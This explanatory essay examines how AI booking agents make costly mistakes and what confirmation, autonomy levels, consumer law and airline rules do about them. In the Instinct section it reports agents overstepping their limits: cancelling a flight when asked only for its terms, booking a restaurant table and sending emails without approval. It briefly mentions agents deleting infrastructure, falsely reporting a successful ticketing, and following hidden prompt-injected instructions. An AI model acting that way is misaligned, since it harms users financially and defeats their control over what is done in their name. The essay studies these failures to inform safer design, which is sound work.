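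A coding agent can write eight versions of a function, test each one, keep one that passes and delete the rest. This works as long as a function that passes the tests is correct. But a booking agent that tries eight times may buy eight tickets. Yao and colleagues left out of their tests a method in which agents reflect on a failure and start over, because real agents "only have one chance to serve the user".

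A booking agent can still repeat every step before the purchase. For example, it could plan the trip eight times and buy only if all eight plans match. That would catch random slips, but if the traveler wrote "next Friday" and the model misreads the date, all eight plans may include the same wrong flight. No automatic test can determine which Friday the traveler meant, so testing can't catch this error the way it can catch a wrong function in software.

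An agent can't undo a mistaken purchase, but τ-bench's policy would let it cancel within 24 hours of booking and book again. It would probably still score zero on the task, because the canceled reservation would stay in the database. Even a full refund would take five to seven business days under the policy, which makes the zero seem less harsh.

### Money and customers

No one loses money in these tests, and the grade doesn't depend on the size of a mistake. An agent gets a zero for charging $50 for a bag that should be free, and also for booking a $4,986 trip (the price of one business-class reservation in the database) for the wrong day. Two agents that each fail 5% of the time would get the same score, even if one's failures were all $50 bag fees and the other's were all $4,986 bookings. Their expected losses per task, before refunds, would be $2.50 and about $249.

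Refusing a legitimate request also counts against the agent as much as making a wrong purchase, although a customer who is refused can usually call the airline. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity, but a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, while the trip costs about 100 times as much as the bag.

Rare but serious failures are even harder to measure. Running 26 tasks five times each produces 130 conversations, so a failure that occurs in one booking in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing.

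The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. They have a fixed goal and usually type clear sentences. *CAST* (2026) describes an extension, τ-trait, that gives them more varied personalities, and Sierra has tested agents on simulated phone calls. In March 2026, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. The best text agents completed about 85%. Many calls failed because the agent misheard a name or email address and couldn't verify the customer, which is much less harmful than booking the wrong flight.

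Simulated customers can also approve mistakes. In one of the 2024 retail tasks, a customer wanted to exchange a desk lamp for a dimmer one. GPT-4o offered two lamps, and the customer picked one that was as bright as the old lamp. The agent then listed the details of the old and new lamps, including "medium" brightness for each, and the customer confirmed the exchange. Yao and colleagues list this as a possible limitation of the simulation, but argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that the agent has to cope with them.

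## Asking the user to confirm before the agent acts

For most consumer agents, the nearest substitute for code review is confirmation, which means asking the user to approve a specific action before the agent takes it. Users know what they meant, so they can catch mistakes that no automatic test can, such as a flight on the wrong Friday. In the expected-loss formula, confirmation raises d, the chance that someone catches an error before it takes effect.

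Asking the user to confirm is usually a weaker check than code review. A pull request can wait for days while tests run and a colleague reads it. A confirmation request goes to the person who gave the instruction, who may be reading it on a phone in a checkout line while the fare goes up.

### OpenAI's consumer agents

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used websites through its own browser. According to Futurism, OpenAI said in its announcement that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. Futurism saw a tension in this, because a user who has to check the agent's work can't walk away and let it act on their behalf.

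ChatGPT agent, released later that year, combined Operator with OpenAI's research tool. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the agent would ask permission "before taking actions of consequence" and that users could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop it at any point. ChatGPT's shopping checkout was stricter and required the buyer to agree to each step of a purchase, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). Fortune could easily imagine users letting ChatGPT buy things without checking with them first.

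ChatGPT agent also refused some tasks, and on certain websites it had a "watch mode". The version in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, pauses on some sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The Atlas version also can't download files or install browser extensions, and these bans work even if the user isn't paying attention. Watching works only if the user spots the mistake and reacts in time, while a confirmation holds the action until the user answers.

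OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now refers people to other products, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. Its main personal assistant is now the "dot", an agent it launched on September 29, 2026, according to *Introducing dots*. A dot has its own computer and keeps working between conversations. Its tasks include travel arrangements and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

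A dot can also propose actions the user didn't ask for. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Asking for this approval takes more explanation than confirming a request like "book me a flight to Denver", because the user may be at work when the message arrives and doesn't already know what the dot is proposing or why.

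OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which users can set, and a separate check that OpenAI has added before a dot acts.

*Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* contains OpenAI's most detailed rules, which cover apps that users connect to ChatGPT, such as email or a calendar. Under the strictest setting, ChatGPT asks before reading from an app. Under the next, it reads freely but asks before changing anything. A third setting approves low-risk actions automatically. The loosest, which OpenAI warns carries elevated risk, lets ChatGPT take any supported action without asking. The standard account-wide menu omits this setting, although individual apps may offer it.

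Under OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT, an action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Examples include purchases, sharing health information, deleting files and sending email. ChatGPT may refuse a sensitive request without giving the user a chance to approve it. The user can sometimes choose "Always allow", but not for actions that need additional safety review. The rules leave a lot to the system's judgment, since they set no price above which a purchase counts as high-risk. They also include no figures on how often ChatGPT misjudges a risk.

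Approving access is also different from approving an action. Since December 2, 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If an airline's website has the user's credit card on file, the login approval may be the last technical barrier before a purchase, and any further protection depends on the dot asking again before it pays.

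Businesses can put the approval requirement in the payment system, outside the agent. The payments company Stripe lets a business require approval before anyone creates a refund or changes a bank account, according to its *Set up two-party approvals*. For payouts and outbound transfers, the business can require approval only if the request came through an access key marked as belonging to an agent. It can also require approval for changes to the approval rules, so an agent can't remove the requirement on its own. Consumers rarely have a second person to ask, so a traveler booking through an agent usually both gives the instruction and reviews the result.

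### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice that is separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every action. Its running example is an agent that researches and writes a report. For a flight booking, the five roles might look like this:

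| Level | User's role | How the flight gets booked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveler searches and books, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the traveler can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks about preferences, such as whether a stopover is acceptable |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a flight and asks for a yes or no before paying |
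| 5 | Observer | The agent books the flight, and the traveler can only read a log or switch the agent off |

Confirmation is typical of level 4, where the agent contacts the user only if it gets stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. Agents at lower levels ask for approval too, but they also ask open questions. A yes-or-no question can leave a misunderstanding unnoticed. A traveler with a dinner in Denver might approve a flight that lands at 9:40 p.m. without thinking of the dinner, but would probably mention it if the agent asked what time they needed to arrive.

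The essay recommends level 4 for tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm, and level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise. Booking a flight doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the agent makes many small decisions while comparing 40 flights and then spends $600 in one step. It probably makes more sense for the traveler to change roles along the way, as an observer during the search, a consultant on preferences and an approver at the payment.

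*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something can be about as risky as a level 5 agent that does it alone. A traveler who approves every request without reading it gets no protection from the confirmation step.

### What a confirmation should show

"Book the flight to Denver for $312?" is a poor confirmation because it leaves out the date, which the agent got wrong in the earlier example. A useful confirmation shows the exact action, its cost, which parts are irreversible, and how long the user has to undo the rest. It should also show something to compare the action with. The details below are invented.

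| | Flight | Trade | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Buy one economy ticket, Chicago to Denver, Monday, March 15, 8:05 a.m., for Ana Ruiz | Buy 40 shares of Acme at no more than $125 each | Renew lisinopril (a blood pressure drug), 10 mg once a day for 90 days, at the Main Street pharmacy |
| Cost | $312, including one checked bag | At most $5,000, plus fees | $12 |
| What nobody can undo | The airline keeps the whole fare after the deadline | A completed purchase, which Ruiz can only offset by selling at the new price | Any dose the patient has taken |
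| Time limit | Free cancellation until 6:40 p.m. tomorrow | Until the order goes through, possibly within seconds | Until the patient collects the pills |
| Compare with | "You wrote: Sunday the 14th" | This would use 60% of the cash in the account | The patient has started taking potassium supplements since the last renewal |

The last row of the flight column quotes the traveler's own words because an agent that misread the date would probably repeat the mistake in a summary of the request. The flight details should also come directly from the airline's checkout page, because the agent might report a Sunday flight when the cart contains a Monday one. In Grigorev's case, a list taken from Terraform would have shown that "destroy" covered the whole course platform.

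A stock's price can change between the agent's request for confirmation and the user's answer. If a user approves "buy 40 shares at the market price" at $125 and the order goes through at $140, she pays $600 more than she expected. The confirmation therefore needs a maximum price, and it should expire after a short time. Robinhood, a stock-trading app, offers previews of its agents' trades, but a preview protects the user only if the order that goes through matches it. Similarly, an approval of code on GitHub protects the user only if the merged code matches what was approved.

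The prescription is the cheapest of the three actions and could do the most harm. Taking lisinopril with potassium supplements can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels, so a rule that requires confirmation only above $100 would miss it. The patient can confirm the pharmacy and say which other pills they take, but most patients can't judge whether the combination is safe. A doctor or pharmacist should judge that, and Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals includes review by doctors.

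### When approval becomes routine

People may approve a wrong action for two reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The other is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. Asking less often should help with fatigue but does little about automation bias, because a user may trust a confident, well-written request even if it is the only one that day. Showing the user's own words next to the airline's details probably helps more with automation bias.

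Companies that make agents report both problems. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. Neither company says how often this happens. Both were explaining a product that asks users less often, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

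The incidents in earlier sections fit the same pattern. Grigorev's decision to let the agent run "destroy" looks more like automation bias than fatigue, and so does the *Royal Majesty* crew's trust in a faulty navigation system. These cases show that people can miss serious errors, but they provide little evidence of how many of a hundred wrong bookings a traveler would approve. A company could estimate this rate by occasionally showing users a confirmation with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong date, and canceling the action whatever they answer.

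Travelers may stop reading confirmations carefully because errors are rare. If an agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, there is about an even chance that the first 34 are all right. By then the traveler has learned that reading the confirmations makes no difference. In the earlier example, a check that raised d from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the expected loss per booking from $4.20 to $0.60. If the traveler reads only one confirmation in four with that much care, d averages 0.45 and the expected loss is $3.30, so the check saves $0.90 per booking instead of $3.60.

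A more accurate agent gives the traveler less reason to read confirmation requests. But if the agent's error rate fell to 0.1% and the traveler stopped reading them, the expected loss would be 21 cents, still less than for the careful traveler using the worse agent. Complacency is therefore a weak argument against better agents, though a stronger one against relying on confirmation to prevent rare, very expensive errors.

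### Approving each action or being able to intervene

One position is that the user should approve every consequential action. The best argument for it is that approval comes before any harm, whereas intervention usually comes after something has started to go wrong. Approval also doesn't require the user to be watching, which matters when an agent works overnight. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to intervene.

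Approval also helps when someone has tampered with the agent's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their defenses against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails can fail. If such an instruction makes a booking agent buy something else, the user's earlier approval of the plan doesn't protect them. A confirmation that shows the payee and amount taken from the checkout page gives the user a chance to notice the problem.

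Anthropic holds that people need to be able to intervene when it matters but don't have to approve each step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude shows its whole plan for the user to edit or approve, and the user can still step in while Claude carries it out. Anthropic finds that users tend to want a say in the overall strategy more than in individual steps. If booking a trip takes 40 actions, a traveler who has to approve all 40 may give the payment no more attention than a click on "sort by price". Approving one plan with a budget, a date and a limit of one stop might catch more mistakes.

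The evidence for this position comes mostly from coding, where experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic also trains Claude on ambiguous situations, rewarding it for pausing to ask instead of assuming. This helps when the agent detects that it is unsure, but if it has misread the 14th as the 15th, it detects no uncertainty that would make it pause.

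In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic lets users require approval for particular actions. For example, a user can let Claude read their calendar freely but make it ask before sending an invitation. OpenAI lets users skip approval for low-risk actions. The two companies disagree mainly about medium-risk actions, such as buying a ticket that the traveler can cancel within a day.

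For that ticket, intervention may work better than confirmation. Suppose the agent books without asking and immediately sends a receipt, and the traveler catches 70% of wrong bookings in time for a full refund. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss is $2.52 per booking, compared with $3.30 for a traveler who reads one confirmation in four and $0.60 for one who reads them all carefully. The choice therefore depends on whether people read receipts more carefully than confirmations, and neither company has published a comparison.

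With a crypto transfer, by contrast, intervening afterward recovers nothing, so the expected loss stays at $100. If careful reading raises d by 0.6, as it did for the flight, even someone who reads one confirmation in four lowers the expected loss to $85. That is still far too high for most people, and a hard limit on the transfer amount would help more.

A user who intervenes after the agent acts is too late to undo the purchase of a nonrefundable ticket, a market order that goes through in a second, or an email that reveals someone's diagnosis. The user has more time to cancel a hotel room with free cancellation or a fixed-price order that hasn't gone through yet. A patient may have a day or two before collecting a wrong prescription, but has no reason to use that time without knowing that the drug is dangerous.

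## Personal assistants that book and cancel flights

An airline's booking system will sell a valid ticket for the wrong day, so the airline does little to help an agent catch its mistakes. These are the likely errors at each step of a booking.

| Step | Likely error | Who could notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Right city, wrong date or airport | The traveler, before payment if the agent shows the flight, or on reading the receipt |
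| Fare rules | Picking the cheapest fare, which allows no changes | Often nobody, until the traveler's plans change |
| Passenger name | A nickname, or the parent's name on a child's ticket | The traveler on reading the receipt, or airline staff at check-in |
| Payment | Paying again after the page freezes | The traveler, within minutes from a card alert or weeks later from a statement |
| Ticketing | Reporting success when the airline has reserved a seat but issued no ticket | The traveler, if the receipt has no ticket number, or staff at check-in |
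| Change or cancellation | Canceling the wrong trip, or canceling when asked a question | The traveler, on reading the cancellation email |

In nearly every row, the traveler is one of the people who might notice the mistake. The only others are check-in staff, and by check-in it is usually too late to fix the mistake cheaply.

An agent can also cause trouble by trying to fix its own mistake. Suppose it notices that it booked the wrong day and buys a second ticket before dealing with the first. The website terms of American Airlines (2025) allow the airline to cancel improper reservations without notice if a customer has several to the same place around the same date, so the traveler may not get to choose which one to keep.

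Those terms make agents awkward to use in other ways. Customers must confirm that they aren't using an outside service to access the site, unless that service has American's written permission. American also refuses virtual credit cards, substitute card numbers that can carry their own spending limit and so are an obvious way to cap an agent's purchases. Its terms ban automated re-shopping, which American Airlines' *Conditions of Carriage* define as rebooking the same trip by robot to get a lower fare, so an agent may watch for a price drop but not rebook the trip when it finds one. United Airlines has gone further and banned AI agents from booking for customers, as Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*.

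AI companies are making it easier for agents to pay for things. ChatGPT gained a Wallet in November 2026 that lets its agents make purchases, according to Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*.

### Complaints about Instinct

Instinct is an AI assistant that people use by text message. Users can connect it to their credit card, email and password manager. Noah Shinn, who helped create the τ-bench airline test, leads Spear Street Technology, the company that makes Instinct, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026).

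Several users have complained on X about what Instinct did with that access, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). One user said they asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it canceled the flight before showing what that would cost. A man in Los Angeles reported a $200 fee after Instinct booked a restaurant table without his authorization. Direct Message News, citing *Business Insider*, reports that a third user temporarily lost access to the restaurant booking site Resy after Instinct flooded it with reservation attempts.

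The first two claims rest on the users' own posts. It is also unclear when the man learned of the booking, because Direct Message News calls the $200 a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its article. He may have found out only after the meal should have taken place, or before it but too late to cancel for free.

An agent asked how much a customer would get back for cancelling a flight could cancel it by mistake. Some travel websites show the refund only after the customer starts to cancel, and the page that shows it may also have a button that completes the cancellation. A person who only wants information knows to stop there, but an agent that treats the page as an unfinished task may click the button.

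Other users have described similar mistakes with email. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) reports that Instinct sent a reply to a company's PR representative while Bhatia was still working on it. The AI Downside collected several complaints, including one from the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, who reported that Instinct sent an email on her behalf. In Bhatia's case, as in the flight cancellation, the user had asked for a preparatory step and the agent went on to complete the action. These reports make the flight claim more believable, though they don't confirm it.

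Instinct has also worked well for some users. Bhatia used it for a month to track fares, claim missing airline points and get insurance quotes, and was surprised by how well it handled most complicated tasks. A user in Fintech Brain Food's *You know that thing we did?* says it booked a family lunch through a pub's odd web form and later correctly interpreted a vague request to move "that thing" by 90 minutes. People rarely post about an ordinary booking that went fine, so the complaints and praise don't show how often Instinct makes mistakes.

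After the email incident, Bhatia told Instinct to always ask for permission. Restricting an agent's access is more reliable than instructing it, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The links to users' bank accounts that Instinct added in November 2026 were read-only, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026), so Instinct can use them to look up a balance but not to move money. Airline accounts generally don't offer read-only access, and the login or confirmation code that lets an agent read a ticket's terms usually lets it cancel the ticket too.

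### When the airline's own software changes the booking

American Airlines also changes customers' bookings without asking them. Its Automated ReAccommodation system (AURA) predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to a later flight. In August 2026 it moved the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen and the media consultant Beverly Hallberg off connections that were also running late, according to Elliott Report's *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*. Hallberg got her original booking back by phoning American during a long wait on the tarmac.

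American has good reasons to act early, because seats on later flights fill up and a passenger in the air may not be able to answer a question. The airline reports that the technology has cut customers' average delay in reaching their destination by 25% since 2023. It also reported that in 2023, 19% more customers flew the option it had rebooked them on. The 19% increase is weak evidence that customers liked the option, since some may have flown it only because their old seat was gone.

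The average can improve even if the system often moves people who would have made their flight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger has a 90% chance of missing a connection. If AURA moves her now, she arrives three hours late. Otherwise, she arrives on time if she makes the connection and six hours late if she misses it, because the next flight will be full by then. Her expected delay if she keeps her booking is 5.4 hours, so moving her is the better choice. The complaints come from the one in ten passengers in her position who would have arrived on time.

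A reader of the Elliott Report proposed giving the passenger a seat on the later flight while holding the original one until boarding closes. In the example, that would lower her expected delay to 2.7 hours and make a wrong prediction harmless to her. However, AURA is partly meant to free up seats for other passengers. Internal documents quoted in View from the Wing's *American Airlines May Now Give Away Your Seat* describe taking those seats from passengers who are "certain to misconnect". A passenger whose seat has already gone to someone else may not be able to get it back by phone.

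Some of American's other tools leave the decision to a person. One looks for departing flights that could wait a few minutes for late passengers and proposes holding them, according to American Airlines' *Technology is making travel even easier this summer* (2025). Another changes a passenger's seat automatically, but only after the passenger asks for a particular kind of seat, according to McCarthy's *American Airlines Launches Automated Seat-Swapping Tool in App*.

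A passenger whom AURA moves by mistake probably has no claim to compensation. US rules require airlines to pay up to $2,150 when they deny boarding to someone with a confirmed seat on an oversold flight. The Elliott Report concludes that neither August case came close to breaking federal law, because Thiessen kept flying and Hallberg got her seat back.

### What a traveler can cancel for free

The Department of Transportation's 24-hour rule is the best protection in the United States against an agent's mistaken purchase. It requires airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment, or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The rule applies only to bookings made at least a week before departure.

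The rule covers US and foreign airlines that fly to, from or within the United States, except those that operate only small aircraft. It doesn't bind online travel agencies, although many offer something similar. An airline can comply by offering only the free hold, so if an agent skips the hold and pays immediately, the traveler may have no right to cancel for free.

The 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, even if the traveler is asleep. The rule covers only cancellation, so a traveler who cancels a ticket for the wrong date has to book the right one at the current price. If an agent cancels a flight by mistake, as Instinct reportedly did, the rule doesn't entitle the traveler to get the booking back.

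Other bookings may not work the same way. Jason Wagner bought a $3,519 Mexico vacation package from Expedia after its chatbot promised a full refund for cancellation within 24 hours. He canceled and got half his money back, according to Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?*.

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover passenger transport. European rules on refunds and compensation apply when the airline cancels or delays a flight, or denies someone boarding. A traveler whose agent picked the wrong date therefore depends on the fare rules or a grace period the airline chooses to offer.

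### A $420 ticket for the wrong date

Suppose a traveler asks for a flight to Denver on the 14th and the agent buys a $420 ticket for the 15th. It books three weeks ahead on the website of a US airline that allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking. After that, a basic fare can't be changed or refunded. A standard fare can be changed without a fee, but the traveler pays any difference in price. For simplicity, both fares cost $420.

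A seat on the 14th still costs $420 two hours later, $470 after three days, and $690 at the airport on the day of the flight. The table shows how much more the traveler pays than if the agent had booked the right date.

| When the traveler notices | Basic fare | Standard fare |
|---|---|---|
| After two hours | $0 | $0 |
| After three days | $470 | $50 |
| At the airport on the 14th | $690 | $270 |

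After two hours, the traveler cancels and rebooks, and at worst has $840 charged to the card until the refund arrives. After three days, a traveler with a basic ticket has to abandon it and buy another for $470, while one with a standard ticket pays only the $50 difference.

At the airport, someone with a day to spare could go home and fly on the 15th instead, which costs less than any new ticket. If the agent made the opposite mistake and booked the 13th, the flight has already left, and many airlines cancel a ticket's remaining value when the passenger doesn't show up. The loss could then be $690 on either fare.

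The result after two hours also depends on how far ahead the flight was booked. If the trip were five days away, the 24-hour rule would not apply, and a traveler with a basic ticket could lose the full $420 even after noticing the error the same evening.

An agent told to find the cheapest ticket will tend to pick the fare on which its mistakes cost the most. But a more flexible standard fare may not be worth the extra money. On the earlier figures, 1.4% of bookings go wrong without anyone catching them in time. If the traveler notices each of these after three days, a standard fare saves $420 per wrong booking, or about $6 averaged over all bookings. Airlines often charge more than that for the upgrade. A traveler who catches the mistake by reading the receipt on the first day saves the full $470 without paying for the upgrade.

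### Disputing the charge

A traveler whose agent books a flight for the wrong day may not be able to get the credit card company to reverse the purchase. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but it defines unauthorized use as use by somebody without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The traveler probably gave the agent that authority by connecting a card and asking it to book a flight.

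The rules for debit cards are more explicit. A consumer who gives someone a card is liable for that person's purchases, even ones the consumer didn't permit, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The regulators who wrote this rule were thinking of relatives and coworkers, and it is still unclear how it applies to software. A traveler whose agent has made one unwanted purchase should disconnect the card from the agent and tell the bank that the agent may no longer use it.

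Cardholders can also dispute a charge if the seller didn't deliver what they agreed on, generally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. This works if an airline charges twice for one ticket. It is unlikely to work if the agent booked the wrong date, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered. British law makes the credit card company liable alongside the seller for many purchases over £100, but again only if the seller broke the contract or misled the customer.

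The Los Angeles restaurant booking is a harder case, because the man says he never authorized it. The restaurant could reply that it received a valid card number and that its terms included the fee. The bank would then have to decide whether the agent's access to the card for some purchases gave it apparent authority to make this one.

Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. Flagship Advisory Partners' *Flagship Market Monitor Credit Issuing Q1 2026* (2026) describes a service in which an AI agent shops with "Amex-backed protection" and without seeing the user's card number. Such protection would help someone whose agent booked the wrong date only if it covers the agent's mistakes as well as fraud.

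### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on an airline's AI comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to book right away and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was, in the tribunal's words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about $575, as Elliott (2026) recounts in *Pace the frontier?*.

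The legal question was whether Air Canada had negligently misrepresented how to claim the discount, according to Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada AI Chatbot Decision*. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers reasonable care, that it carelessly gave out false information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The airline's main defense was that the correct information appeared elsewhere on its site. In a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that he saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

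Wagner could make a similar argument against Expedia, because the chatbot belonged to the seller. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, certainly not American ones.

The Air Canada ruling also doesn't settle who pays when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. In the Denver example, the airline told the truth about its flights and sold what the agent ordered, so it misrepresented nothing. If anything, the reasoning behind the ruling favors the airline. Law professors Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau had expected the result because they hold the principal behind an AI agent responsible, according to the University of Ottawa's *Air Canada chatbot court case*. Air Canada was the principal behind its chatbot, but the principal behind a personal booking agent is arguably the traveler.

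Under American's terms, customers who let an AI tool use the site already assume all responsibility for what it does there. Most US states also have a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the individual transaction. So the traveler probably can't get out of the purchase by pointing out that an AI made it.

The traveler may still have a claim against the company that makes the agent. Direct Message News argues that the law is far from settled, because the rules about agents who act for others assume that the agent is a person or a corporation. The outcome will probably depend on the company's terms of service, how far consumer law lets it disclaim liability for mistakes, and what the traveler can prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and it would similarly help a traveler who asked for the 14th to keep the message.

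## United Airlines' ban on outside booking agents

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines announced that it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travelers. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) mentions Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples of agents that consumers now use for shopping.

On the same day, United changed its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The contract now prohibits using AI agents "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from United, as Schlappig (2026) reports in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*. The ban also covers checking in passengers and changing their accounts, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026).

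The contract defines an AI agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a passenger, including browsers with built-in AI. The definition applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveler who checks the date, price and fare rules before approving the agent's booking therefore still breaks the contract.

Software that only searches for flights also counts as an AI agent under this definition, but the clause prohibits only ticketing and purchases, so a traveler could let an agent compare flights and then buy the ticket personally. The agent may still have no right to search United's website, because United's updated terms require written permission for AI agents (Southern, 2026, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). Search engines can still index the public pages.

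Vasile (2026) reports in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* that United's announcement was aimed at "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants", and that the airline plans to keep them from booking through travel agencies and aggregators too. Vasile calls this the first such move by a US airline, but the change is smaller than it sounds because American Airlines' website terms already required written permission for outside services. Written permission is also the best available answer to what counts as authorized.

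United can cancel any reservation that a customer makes in breach of the ban, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). It could therefore cancel even a booking that the agent gets right. In an invented example, if United canceled one in a hundred agent bookings and refunded the fare, and each affected traveler paid $270 more for a late replacement, cancellations would add $2.70 to the expected cost of every agent booking. The agent's own mistakes added $4.20 in the earlier example.

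The airline also promised guidance on how to get help if an agent does something unexpected, according to EconoTimes' *United Plans New Limits on AI Agents Using Its Travel Services* (2026). A customer whose agent spends their miles by mistake may hesitate to ask for help, because they would have to admit to a breach that could lose them the booking.

### United's reasons

United's first concern is account security. It warned that sharing login details with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information and lead to "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". The complaints about Instinct suggest this is a real problem. But the ban also covers guest bookings, which don't require a login and which an agent could pay for with a single-use card number.

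The airline also argued that agents could violate federal rules. Its example was check-in, where, according to Vasile, passengers must confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. The federal rule that best fits this description, section 175.25 of the hazardous materials regulations, is broader and less strict than United's example.

The rule is broader because it covers booking as well as check-in. When passengers buy a ticket, the airline must show them which hazardous materials they can't bring. If that isn't practical, it must do so before issuing the boarding pass. It must show them the information again at check-in. The rule is milder because it only requires passengers who buy a ticket or check in without another person's help to acknowledge that they have seen the information, not to declare what is in their bags.

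An earlier version of the rule might have let an agent click "I acknowledge" for a passenger. The check-in wording printed by GPO (2014), the US Government Publishing Office, accepted an acknowledgment from the passenger or "a person acting on the passenger's behalf". The regulator confirmed in PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #11-0228* (2012) that this also applied to ticket purchases, such as when one person books for a group. Software probably would not have qualified as "a person", though, and the current text, from 2017, no longer contains the phrase.

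So United is probably right that the passenger has to acknowledge the information personally. The airline also has a reason to be careful, because PHMSA's letter holds it responsible for the notice even if somebody else sells the ticket. But these are reasons to make the agent stop and show the passenger the notice, which takes a few seconds, not to ban a booking that the passenger has read and approved.

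The third reason is commercial. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want agents to come between the airline and its customers as online travel agencies did a generation ago, and that flight searches by AI bots already cost the airline money. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines are partly concerned that AI intermediaries "could eventually seek compensation", according to Menon (2026) in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. The German aviation site airliners.de reports that St. George understands the skepticism about such agents, in *United schränkt Zugang für KI-Agenten ein, Jetblue fürchtet Kosten durch Vermittler* (2026).

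It's hard to know how much weight United gives each reason, but its incentives suggest that commissions may matter more to it than booking errors. The traveler usually pays when an agent books the wrong date, whereas the airline would lose $12.60 on every $420 ticket if agents started charging a commission of, say, 3%.

### The case for letting agents in

A traveler who wants to have an agent book flights can point out that people have always let a spouse, an assistant or a travel agent book for them. Airlines don't ask who typed in the passenger's name. The ban also most hurts the people who would benefit most from an agent, such as a blind traveler who finds the airline's website hard to use.

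Agent developers make a similar argument. When Amazon tried to block a shopping agent made by the AI search company Perplexity, Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same permissions as the user.

The comparison with a human assistant has limits, because an AI agent can repeat one mistake across many users' bookings and can be harder to hold responsible than a human travel agent. These are good reasons for agents to identify themselves, so that an airline can block one that malfunctions. A ban discourages this by giving developers a reason to disguise their agents as ordinary customers.

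Other US airlines are also cautious. The details for Delta and Southwest come from Cross.

| Airline | What it allows |
|---|---|
| United | No outside agents without written permission, even if the customer approves the booking |
| American | No outside services on its website without written permission |
| Delta | Bookings and changes through its own assistant, Delta Concierge, but no partnership that lets outside agents book |
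| Southwest | ChatGPT users can browse flights and continue to Southwest's website |

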